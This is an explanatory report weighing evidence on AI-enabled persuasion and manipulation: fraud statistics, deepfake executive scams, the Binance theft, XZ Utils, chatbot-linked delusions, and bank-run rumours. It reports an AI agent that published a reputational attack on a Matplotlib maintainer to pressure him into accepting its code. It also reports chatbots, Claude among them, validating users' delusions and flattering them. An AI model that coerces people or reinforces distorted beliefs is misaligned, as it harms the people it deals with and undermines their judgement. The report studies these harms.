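Several writers think the laboratory results greatly exaggerate what AI can do outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), the most definite of them, argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain made similar criticisms of the *Nature* study.

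Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion worked well, its effects would be visible by now. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms and lost heavily. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of that money went on advertisements that weren't interactive, and many other things influence an election. The low response to campaign texts is better evidence for Tadepalli's argument, because it shows directly where the attempts failed.

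Linch more tentatively places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include holding attention and building relationships. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside them. Simon accepts that the persuasive ability is real, but expects that the difficulty of getting people's attention and then changing their settled views will limit its use for the foreseeable future.

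One reply, which Linch takes seriously, is that researchers have not yet drawn out the models' full ability. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote for posts like those on r/ChangeMyView, the model scored at about the 78th percentile, 20 points below the AI accounts in the live experiment. The comparison is loose, because the contractors judged the quality of an argument, while posters in the live experiment judged its effect on themselves. Still, ethical rules prevent researchers from trying many of the methods a criminal would use, and published studies usually lag behind the newest models.

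More persuasive arguments would not by themselves help an AI get people's attention. If 99 texts in 100 lead nowhere, a model that argues twice as well still reaches the same few people. But most experiments supply the AI with an audience, so they don't measure how well it can attract one. It might be poor at this, or it might strike up friendships as well as it debates policy. The laboratory evidence could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic on this point.

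Another reply is that successful manipulation often goes unseen. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that some attempts at foreign interference may come to light much later, and that people who have been targeted have "an incentive not to publicise such information". Victims may not even know they were manipulated, like the specialists who left the AI agent out of their explanations.

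This argument is stronger for small attacks than for large ones. A campaign that changed millions of votes would probably leave some trace in polls or results, while manipulating one official or accountant might leave none. But a lack of reports is no reason to think that such small attacks are common.

For serious damage, the most important reply is that an attacker may need only one target. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a capable AI could work on someone through their allies, their constituents and almost everything they read. The target would have trouble ignoring this pressure, and the competing messages that normally protect people might come from the same operator. No field test has come close to this situation, which would require control over much of the target's surroundings.

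A low response rate protects people less when the operator doesn't care who responds. A fraudster can text a million strangers and concentrate on the 10,000 who answer, who may well include the loneliest and most trusting. A cold message to one particular finance director will probably fail, so an operator who needs that director would have to study them, approach through a colleague or supplier, and try again if the first attempt got no answer. We can't estimate how often such an effort would succeed from the figures for campaign texts, because those texts went to voters who had no reason to expect them and lost nothing by ignoring them.

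## Recorded harm to individuals

Criminals already try to talk huge numbers of people out of their savings, which researchers can't do. Police and banks record much of the money lost, but they can't reliably tell how much of it criminals would have taken without AI. The most serious harms that people have linked to chatbots, including deaths, come from conversations that no attacker directed, so they are uncertain evidence of what an attacker could do.

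### Fraud losses and the share that involves AI

In 2025, people and companies reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) breaks these losses down by type of crime and counts the complaints that mention AI. The percentages below are calculated from its figures.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share of losses |
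|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints, including other types | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

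Investment fraud accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses and cost about $118,000 per complaint, enough to wipe out many people's savings. Distress scams, in which a criminal clones a relative's voice to fake an emergency, accounted for just over $5 million.

The true share of losses involving AI could be well above or below 4.3%. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. Victims who never realised they were talking to a machine, like most participants in the trial by Gressel and colleagues, won't mention AI, and the FBI thinks many victims don't know how far AI was involved. The label can also cover scams that used no AI, because someone cheated by a swindler advertising an "AI trading system" will probably mention it in their complaint.

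AI-related investment complaints involved losses of about $145,000 each, compared with $117,000 for other investment complaints. AI may make these frauds more profitable, or people who lose more may investigate more thoroughly and write fuller complaints that mention AI.

Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI wouldn't show how much damage AI had added, because a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages might have stolen the same money without one. Figures covering many years could help, but the FBI did not record references to AI in its 2023 and 2024 data.

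Trends in other countries offer a rough check. In Britain, losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025 to a record £221.5 million, and losses to romance scams rose by 23% to a record £39.2 million, according to UK Finance, the trade body for banks. But losses to criminals posing as the police, a bank or another organisation fell by 12%, to £92.4 million. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) reports that losses to investment and romance scams both fell by about 11%, to A$838 million and A$140 million. Total reported scam losses rose by 8% to A$2.2 billion, still below the A$3.1 billion reported in 2022.

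Criminals in all three countries could use much the same AI tools over this period, so losses would probably have moved in the same direction if AI were the main influence on them. Differences in defences may matter more. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the industry credits its investment in prevention for the fall in impersonation scams. British banks check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay. This can expose someone posing as a bank, but it does little for a victim who intends to pay the swindler. In the United States, by contrast, losses to government impersonation among people aged 60 and over nearly doubled in a year, from $208 million to $413 million.

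AI may still have made losses in each country higher than they would otherwise have been. The figures also lag behind events, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what happened, and many never report it. An Australian survey found that almost 30% of people who had experienced a scam had no contact with an authority about it. Most of them probably lost little or nothing, but the National Anti-Scam Centre notes that shame can also stop victims of romance scams from reporting large losses.

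### From the first message to the loss

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud. The FBI describes how it usually works. The fraudster makes contact through a text, an advertisement, social media or a dating app, then quickly moves the conversation to a private messaging service, where the victim often joins an investment group run by supposed insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, sees invented profits and may be offered loans to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees, collect what they can and disappear. Other criminals may then offer to recover the money for a fee.

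The FBI says fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim. They also make fake videos and voices of celebrities or executives endorsing their schemes. Both mainly help fraudsters find victims and gain their trust. The later stages of the fraud depend more on a convincing website, a way to move the money and the experienced staff whom Gressel and colleagues describe.

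Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia currently force victims of human trafficking to do much of the work of running the scams. AI could therefore save an operator a lot of labour without changing much for the person being scammed. In the damage formula, it would raise the number of people targeted, and perhaps the reach, more clearly than the damage per success.

These frauds also take long enough that other people have time to step in. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024. That is still small compared with the losses in a single year.

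### Blackmail and attacks on reputation

Money is a poor measure of harm when the operator threatens someone's reputation. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim unless they pay or send more images. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. People under 20 made 11,316 of the reports and lost about $115 each on average, compared with 6,121 reports and an average loss of about $2,400 among people aged 60 or over. Younger victims had less money to take, and many blackmailers want more images from them rather than cash. According to the FBI, shame and fear often keep victims from asking for help.

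Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation as defined here, but blackmailers often use both. They commonly begin by posing as someone the victim's age who wants a relationship, and a chatbot could help with that stage. Image generators could make this deception unnecessary, because a blackmailer could use an ordinary photograph to fabricate a sexual one. The National Anti-Scam Centre distinguishes criminals who have intimate images from those who only pretend to. Fabricated images fall between these cases, because the victim knows the image is fake but may still fear that friends or classmates will believe it.

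It isn't clear how common extortion with fabricated images is. The FBI counted 1,764 AI-related extortion complaints in 2025, with losses of $2.9 million, but that category covers every kind of extortion, and a complaint can mention AI without involving a fabricated image. The count also omits victims who are too ashamed to come forward.

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a small change meant to speed up Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

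At first nobody knew who had set up the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun. Later that month its owner came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the owner switched it between several AI models. The owner called the project a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. According to The Decoder, the owner denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

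The denial comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to avoid blame, so it remains uncertain who directed the attack. If the account is true, the agent chose both the target and the tactic on its own. If it is false, this was an ordinary case of harassment in which a person used AI to write the insults. Shambaugh treats it as the first known case of its kind and worries that agents could carry out blackmail threats.

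The agent had little leverage over Shambaugh, who recognised what was happening and could answer in public. A similar post might do more harm to someone who never learns of it, such as a job applicant whose prospective employer finds it. An agent would also be more dangerous if it had private information it could threaten to reveal.

### Severe harm without an attacker

No operator seems to have directed the chatbots in the most serious cases. One involved Jaswant Singh Chail, the Replika user whom Feldman and colleagues cite in their scenario about steering vulnerable people. On Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* calls this an extreme example and says he already had several mental health problems.

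Chail told the chatbot about his plan, and it replied with approval. Its replies may have strengthened his resolve, but we can't know whether he would have acted on the plan without them.

According to 404 Media, people have made more serious claims in several lawsuits against the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, alleging that their products assisted or encouraged suicides, murders, mass shootings and years of harassment. These allegations give only one side's account. The lawsuits could still produce unusually good evidence, because a court can compel a company to hand over complete chat logs and can compare them with medical records, but a settlement might keep that evidence private. A verdict against a company would not establish how dangerous chatbots are in general, since liability can depend on whether the company designed its product carefully or gave adequate warnings.

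Doctors have described patients who developed delusions after using chatbots heavily. Many people call this "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a case of new psychosis in a chatbot user. They say it remains unclear how far such cases are new illnesses rather than existing problems that got worse.

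Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 press reports of delusions linked to chatbot use for *Lancet Psychiatry*. According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, he found that chatbots could validate or amplify delusions, especially grandiose ones. Some chatbots told users in mystical language that they had special spiritual importance. Morrin found no evidence that chatbots cause other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disorganised thinking, so he prefers the term "AI-associated delusions". It is unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable.

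Delusions about being in danger could lead someone to hurt other people. Tech Edition's *AI chatbots linked to rise in delusional thinking, report warns* gives a second-hand account of a 52-year-old man in Northern Ireland who turned to the chatbot Grok for comfort after his cat died. Within weeks, he reportedly believed that people from xAI, the company that made Grok, were coming to kill him, and was waiting for them at three in the morning with a hammer and a knife.

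### How often it happens

The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that researchers identified 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis at a large American medical centre, or about one in 7,700 (0.013%) of those who received psychiatric care there. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that such patients may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs.

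In most of the 28 cases, the chatbot reinforced ideas that were already distorted. In three, it seems to have triggered symptoms in people who had been healthy, and in one it helped build a harmful story during the conversation. The patients did not differ from others in how many hospital stays, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts they had, so these standard warning signs might not have identified them in advance.

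The high share of first episodes may mean that chatbots can trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise not have developed it, or that people at the start of an illness talk to chatbots more as they try to make sense of strange new thoughts. The patients were younger than average, which fits both explanations, since younger people may use chatbots more. The count could be too low, because doctors who never ask about chatbots are unlikely to record their use.

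In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could undermine the user's judgement or control over their life. They found severe forms in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, with much higher rates when people discussed personal subjects such as relationships.

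In some of these conversations, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted or were someone of great importance. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people based only on the user's description, or wrote entire personal messages that users appear to have sent word for word. Such conversations became more common over time, and the researchers could not explain why.

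The researchers measured the potential for harm, and as Futurism points out, nobody knows how many of these users were actually harmed. If each case did lead to serious harm, a rate of one in 1,000 conversations would be alarming, given how many conversations people have with chatbots every day. Because the rate is per conversation, it doesn't show what share of users ever have such a conversation. The data also covered only consumer use of Claude, and other companies' models may behave better or worse.

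Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. This fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot trained to win approval learned to encourage susceptible users in harmful behaviour. It also suggests that victims may not notice or complain, since people may enjoy conversations that are bad for them.

### Could an adversary cause delusions on purpose?

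*Manipulating Minds*, a study by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer for the research institute RAND, examines whether a hostile state or an advanced AI system could cause these accidental harms on purpose, by inducing psychosis in a chosen group or at scale, and what damage that might do.

Their leading explanation for the known cases is a feedback loop. The user voices an unusual belief, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user returns with a stronger version. Over many conversations, the chatbot's agreeableness and the user's vulnerability reinforce each other. They regard this as a hypothesis because the evidence is too sparse and uneven to confirm it.

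Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* puts the number of cases in the report at 49, while the Iranian news agency Mehr News puts it at 43. According to Mehr News, the cases came mainly from press reports and databases of AI incidents, and most were not fatal. People stopped taking their medication, withdrew from others, changed in personality or went into psychiatric hospital. Most of those affected had earlier mental health conditions or delusions, though a minority may have had none.

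Treyger and colleagues consider three routes to harm: chatbots that reinforce delusions by accident, an adversary who does it deliberately, and a future AI system that pursues harmful goals of its own. *Manipulating Minds* lists four recurring kinds of obstacle, which it describes as technological and practical, biopsychological, market-based and strategic. These are easy to illustrate for a deliberate attack:

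- The operator has to control a chatbot that the target uses often, or persuade the target to switch to one.
- Most people don't lose touch with reality because a machine agrees with them.
- AI companies have commercial reasons to correct behaviour that harms their customers, and a weakness that works this year may be gone the next.
- A state may see little use in a weapon whose effects it can't predict, especially if discovery would bring retaliation.

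RAND therefore expects accidental cases to remain limited in scale and not to be concentrated among people whose jobs matter to national security. It is more worried about deliberate attacks on individuals or small groups. One official with impaired judgement could do more damage than thousands of deluded members of the public, although the official's colleagues might notice the change.

An operator who sets out to reinforce delusions would have several advantages over a chatbot that does so by accident. The operator can look for people who are isolated, grieving or already suspicious, rather than talking to whoever opens the app, and can urge them to keep the conversations secret. By using an open model without safeguards, the operator can also carry on after a commercial product would have suggested seeing a doctor.

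But an attacker would probably find it much harder to control what someone does than to cause chaos in their life. In the known cases, the chatbot mostly followed the user's own ideas, and nobody needed a particular outcome. An attacker who wants an engineer to sabotage a power station needs a specific delusion to produce a specific act. Someone in a psychotic state may be too disorganised to carry out a plan, may confide in a relative, or may end up in hospital first.

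The known cases come from a very large number of users who chose their chatbot, trusted it and talked to it for hours. The rate of one in 7,700 psychiatric patients suggests that an attacker who relied on ordinary chatbot use to disable a particular person would almost certainly fail. The rate doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success with deliberate manipulation, because most of those patients were never targeted.

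Prior vulnerability further limits what can be inferred from these cases. If someone was already becoming ill, the chatbot may have changed the content of their delusions or brought them on sooner without causing the illness. In that case, the chatbot caused less harm than the news report describes. But an attacker could target people because they are vulnerable, so chatbots are more useful to an attacker who can identify such people than the risk to the average user suggests.

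Selective reporting affects both the number and the severity of recorded cases. Journalists write about a man waiting with a hammer, but seldom about someone who argued with a chatbot for a week and then lost interest. Collections of press reports can therefore show what can happen, but not how often. Deliberate attacks might go unreported, since a victim who blames their own illness would have no reason to look for an attacker.

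The clearest evidence that deliberate online pressure can do serious harm comes from human offenders. The FBI is investigating an online group called 764, which coerces children into hurting themselves, harming animals and attempting suicide on live video. Some of the children have died. Coercion gives the group a hold over its victims that an agreeable chatbot lacks, and the group doesn't need to make them psychotic. An operator who used AI to win a child's trust and then turned to threats would be copying a method that already works, so this is a more immediate danger than a machine designed to cause delusions.

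## Recorded harm to companies and markets

A person who falls for a fraud can lose what they own and whatever they can borrow. A deceived employee can lose a company far more, because companies have to let staff spend their money and use their systems. Sebastian Takle, who heads work on financial cybercrime at the Norwegian bank DNB, said in Dagens PS's *AI-klonad röst fick banken att skicka 95 miljoner euro* that fraudsters prefer company accounts because, unlike most private accounts, they hold sums such as five million kroner. Large transfers also attract little notice in a large company, and banks struggle to recover the money once criminals have spread it over foreign accounts or turned it into cryptocurrency.

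Some deceived employees open a file on a work computer rather than pay anyone, and the attacker gains whatever access that computer has. After that, the attacker may not need to deceive anybody else.

Most recorded losses are far smaller than the famous ones. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier, often from a hijacked email account, to redirect a payment. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about it in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 each. Some of the victims were private people, such as house buyers. The average loss per investment fraud complaint in 2025 was similar, at $118,000. So the average company victim seems to lose about as much as a badly defrauded individual, and company losses stand out mainly in the rare, very large cases.

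Early figures from Hong Kong are similarly dominated by one case. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, lists the three deepfake fraud cases that police had recorded since the start of 2023, one of which accounted for about 98% of the money. A deepfake is an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice.

### Faked executives

That case was the fraud against Arup, a British engineering and design firm, which lost about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received an email about confidential payments, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake. The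 employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, and discovered the fraud only after checking with the company.

The police believed the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings, so the people on the screen could not respond to anything. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. Lupa.cz's *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026) says the fake colleagues answered questions, but the police had investigated the case, so their version is probably more accurate.

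If so, AI provided the faces and voices that overcame the employee's doubts about an email, but did none of the arguing that the laboratory experiments measure. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in Hong Kong's cybercrime bureau, said fraudsters impersonate bosses because subordinates generally don't interrupt them, and then leave in a hurry so that nobody can ask for details. A phone call to the real finance chief before any of the 15 transfers would have limited the loss. Nobody had broken into Arup's systems, so its security software had nothing to detect. Rob Greig, the firm's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025).

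Later attempts began in much the same way but ended very differently. The Italian case below comes from Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, which relays a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. The Indian case comes from The Indian Express' *‘Boss scam’* (2026), and the others come from the Hong Kong Government and Dagens PS.

| Target | Approach | Money sent | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
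| Trading company, Hong Kong, May 2024 | Message from a false finance chief, then a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes | Nearly HK$4 million | None reported before payment |
| Truecaller, Sweden, 2025 | Call in the chief executive's cloned voice | None | An employee verified the call |
| Fideuram, Italy, February 2026 | Message from a false chief executive, then a call in a lawyer's cloned voice | About €95 million | Bank noticed irregularities afterwards; about €53 million recovered |
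| Engineering firm, Pune, India, July 2026 | Messages under the chief executive's name and photograph | 5.6 million rupees | Finance chief phoned the real chief executive before sending 15 million more |

The Pune fraudsters apparently did not need AI to get their first payment, and a phone call stopped them from getting a second. The Truecaller employee resisted a cloned voice in much the same way. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a company's payment rules can matter more than how good the imitation is.

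Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, had its own finance department and controls. The fraudsters got around the controls by deceiving the chairman, who then asked the finance department to make the transfers. Staff might have questioned a stranger's request, but this one really came from the chairman. About €36 million is still missing, and the published figures don't account for another €6 million.

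The lawyer's call also gave the chairman a false confirmation. American prosecutors describe the same method in an indictment of three men accused of taking more than $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), someone using AI to imitate the chief executive would tell an employee to contact outside lawyers about a deal, and a fake lawyer would then give the employee bank details. The victims included two hospital systems, a pet food company, a bank in Rhode Island and a British financial technology firm, which lost $11.6 million.

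Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, argues that the fraud could have worked without perfect fakes, because the companies let a convincing voice authorise a payment and the second voice discouraged anyone from checking the first. A call to a number the employee has looked up independently would defeat both voices, however good they were.

People also did much of the persuading. One of the accused allegedly posed as British lawyers, using a handwritten script that included lines to keep victims from talking to their colleagues. No court has convicted the three men on these charges, and one man's lawyers deny them.

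Such attempts seem common. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Help Net Security, 41% of heads of information security reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the previous 12 months, and 36% reported one on a video call. But an incident may be a failed attempt, so the survey doesn't measure how much money companies lost.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea rejected the accusation.

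Binance's first report describes a campaign of several months. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) give the main steps:

- In June, an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered program while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
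- In September, a second engineer who was looking for a new job went through interviews with a company that didn't exist, then downloaded a malicious test assignment onto a work computer.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet engineers' computers. On one of them they found permission to run new software inside Binance's systems.
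- On 29 October, they used this access and stolen credentials to make Binance's systems authorise the transfers.

The attackers deceived the engineer mainly through sham job interviews. According to Mediafax's *Binance explică cum s-a produs atacul cibernetic „extrem de sofisticat”* (2026), they approached the engineer through a legitimate recruitment platform. In a live video interview, a supposed human resources officer showed the engineer a social media account with personal photographs and videos to gain trust. The supposed chief executive held the second interview. By then the request to download a test would have seemed normal, since programmers often do such tests when they apply for a job.

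The attackers got in because the engineer ran the test on a work computer. Internal alerts detected the large transfers on the day of the theft, but the response was too slow. The attackers emptied one cryptocurrency from five wallets in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. They had created authorisations that worked outside the normal withdrawal system, so suspending customer withdrawals wasn't enough, and staff had to devise a way to cancel the authorisations.

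Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the use of the victim's own AI. The attackers otherwise relied on a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, none of which required an AI model, according to Segal.

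That seems right on the public evidence. The day after the theft, two security and finance specialists told The National that there was no sign of AI (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026), but Binance had not yet disclosed the misuse of its tool. The attackers may also have used AI to write messages or prepare the interviews. Similar groups used fake interviews before current AI tools existed, though, so AI would at most have made this part of the attack easier or more convincing.

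The internal tool's role is harder to judge. According to news accounts, it helped the attackers reach the two computers, but the accounts don't explain how. The attackers may simply have used the tool's broad access, or they may have deceived it with misleading instructions. Neither would be manipulation of a person by AI, so it would be wrong to count the whole $6.3 billion as damage from AI manipulation. The loss is better evidence of how much damage can follow once human operators have deceived one employee.

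It also took many attempts. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar lures. With billions at stake, a group can fail dozens of times and still profit, and AI could make each attempt cheaper.

The harm from the loss depends partly on the victim's size. The Block's *Binance* (2026), a generally favourable analysis, puts the theft at about 4.4% of the exchange's assets. Binance repaid its customers from its own money, whereas an earlier exchange, Mt. Gox, lost most of its bitcoin and closed. By 2 December, other industry participants and law enforcement had frozen $2.7 billion to $3 billion of the stolen assets, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). Even if Binance recovers all of that, it will have lost more than $3 billion. Its emergency fund for users holds only half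 of its $1 billion target.

### Bybit and XZ Utils

Two earlier attacks show how much damage people can do through deception with no known help from AI. In February 2025, TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers first broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the supplier of Bybit's wallet software, probably by tricking the developer into running a malicious program. They then altered the web page on which Bybit's managers approved transfers. The managers signed what looked like a routine payment, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet.

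Bybit required several people to approve each transfer, which is a standard protection against one deceived or dishonest employee. The protection failed because all the approvers relied on the same false display. A second approval gives much less protection if both approvers have the same source of information, as the Fideuram chairman found when the lawyer confirmed the executive's message. Bybit's managers could have compared the display with the technical details on their separate signing devices, but those details are hard to read.

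The attack on XZ Utils, a free data compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system, required far more patience. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the program's maintenance. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operator, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin, who had written openly about mental health problems, gradually gave Jia Tan more authority. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that could have let the operator into many of the world's servers.

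Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it the following month while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The altered version had reached only a few test editions of Linux, and nobody has identified a financial loss. If it had spread to the main editions, the damage could have been enormous, though anyone using the access would still have had to choose targets and stay hidden.

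Collin made a reasonable decision, since he was a tired volunteer who needed help and Jia Tan had done good work for two years. Some of the work that won his trust is now easy to automate. AI agents can write useful code and run several consistent personas, so one operator could seek the trust of many maintainers at once. The Matplotlib agent attacked a maintainer within days of having its code rejected, but an operator could instruct another agent to be helpful for years. However, maintainers now receive so many AI-written contributions that useful code may no longer earn as much trust as it did in 2021.

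### False news and share prices

On 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Accounts with paid verification badges helped spread it, including one that posed as part of the news agency Bloomberg. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, as the local fire department announced that there had been no explosion.

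A 0.3% drop in the whole American market is roughly $100 billion on paper, but a brief fall doesn't destroy that much wealth. Anyone who sold at the bottom lost money to whoever bought from them, and most investors did nothing. An operator who had bet on a fall could have profited, but nobody has shown that the people behind the picture traded on it or even meant to move the market.

A fake can have a larger effect when it comes from a more trusted source. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The same index fell by about 0.9% and also recovered within minutes. The attack used no AI or picture, yet it moved prices about three times as much, probably because traders and their automated systems trusted the news agency. The two days differed in other ways, so one comparison can't settle the matter, but it suggests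 that an operator mainly needs a trusted source, which an image generator alone doesn't provide.

Both falsehoods were also easy to disprove, because people near the buildings could see that nothing had happened. A false rumour about a company's secret debts could last longer, and a small company's shares are easier to move than a national index. For comparison, the Binance theft was real and very large. According to The Block, bitcoin fell by 3.5% in the four hours after it, and over the following week fell only slightly more than American shares did.

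### Rumours and bank runs

Banks are more fragile than markets in that even a sound bank can fail if too many customers withdraw their money at once, because it has lent out most of their deposits. A false rumour that a bank is failing might therefore cause it to fail.

In February 2025, two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study of whether AI could start a bank run. They used AI to produce false stories and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe, then showed examples to 500 people in the UK. About a third said they would be extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% said they would be somewhat likely to. They estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits.

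These answers are intentions, and nobody in the study withdrew any money. Moving money takes more time than saying you would, and may mean giving up a good interest rate. A customer with a real account might also check the news, ask a relative or remember that the state insures most ordinary deposits. The £1 million estimate is based on the assumptions that a large share of people who say they would withdraw their money will do so, and that advertisements will reach people who believe them. Earlier experiments on elections and petitions give good reason to doubt both.

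Records of actual withdrawals vary widely:

- In 2019, false WhatsApp messages that Metro Bank was about to close brought queues to a few of its London branches. The bank had recently admitted a real accounting error, and it survived.
- In March 2023, customers of the American bank Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank had announced real losses, and most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full.
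- When Binance reopened withdrawals on 1 November 2026, customers took out a net $3.65 billion in the first nine and a half hours, or 2.1% of its assets.

The Binance customers had seen a real $6.3 billion theft, yet net withdrawals were a tiny fraction of what one might expect from the British survey answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the exchange had frozen withdrawals for several days and promised to cover the losses, which gave people time to calm down, and it reopened only some services at first. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was far worse, but its customers had a good reason to leave. An operator would therefore probably do the most damage by exaggerating a real weakness at a bank with many uninsured deposits, and it would then be hard to tell how much of the run the rumour had caused.

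Regulators have taken the risk of such harm seriously but have not estimated how much damage it could do. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered the separate danger that an AI trading system might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending it. In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the country's financial authorities for waiting to see what AI would do, and called for AI-specific stress tests. In July 2026, India's market regulator warned listed companies about "boss scams", including those that use cloned voices and AI-generated video calls.

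To better test whether a false rumour leads to a bank run, a bank could compare withdrawals by customers who probably saw the rumour with withdrawals by similar customers who probably didn't. Banks hold the data for this but rarely publish it. Without such a comparison, a survey can only show that people find the rumour worrying.

### Companies that decide badly without knowing why

There is no publicly confirmed case of an operator secretly using AI to make a company's decisions worse, as happens in Feldman's story about Ujao. The Binance attackers came close to having the means, because they controlled a computer inside the company for weeks and could use an internal AI tool, but they used their access to steal.

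A bad acquisition or the dismissal of a good engineer is less likely to be investigated than theft, because it leaves no gap in the accounts and executives can usually find an ordinary explanation for it. If staff followed a biased AI agent and then left it out of their explanations, as most of the specialists studied by Herdagdelen and colleagues did, interviewing them wouldn't reveal the cause.

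Even companies that know they were deceived may keep quiet. The Fideuram fraud began in February 2026, the chairman resigned in March for what he called personal reasons, and Reuters reported the fraud only in September. The bank declined to comment. Segal points out that an employee who ran a malicious file during a secret job interview cannot report it without admitting to looking for another job. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such employees.

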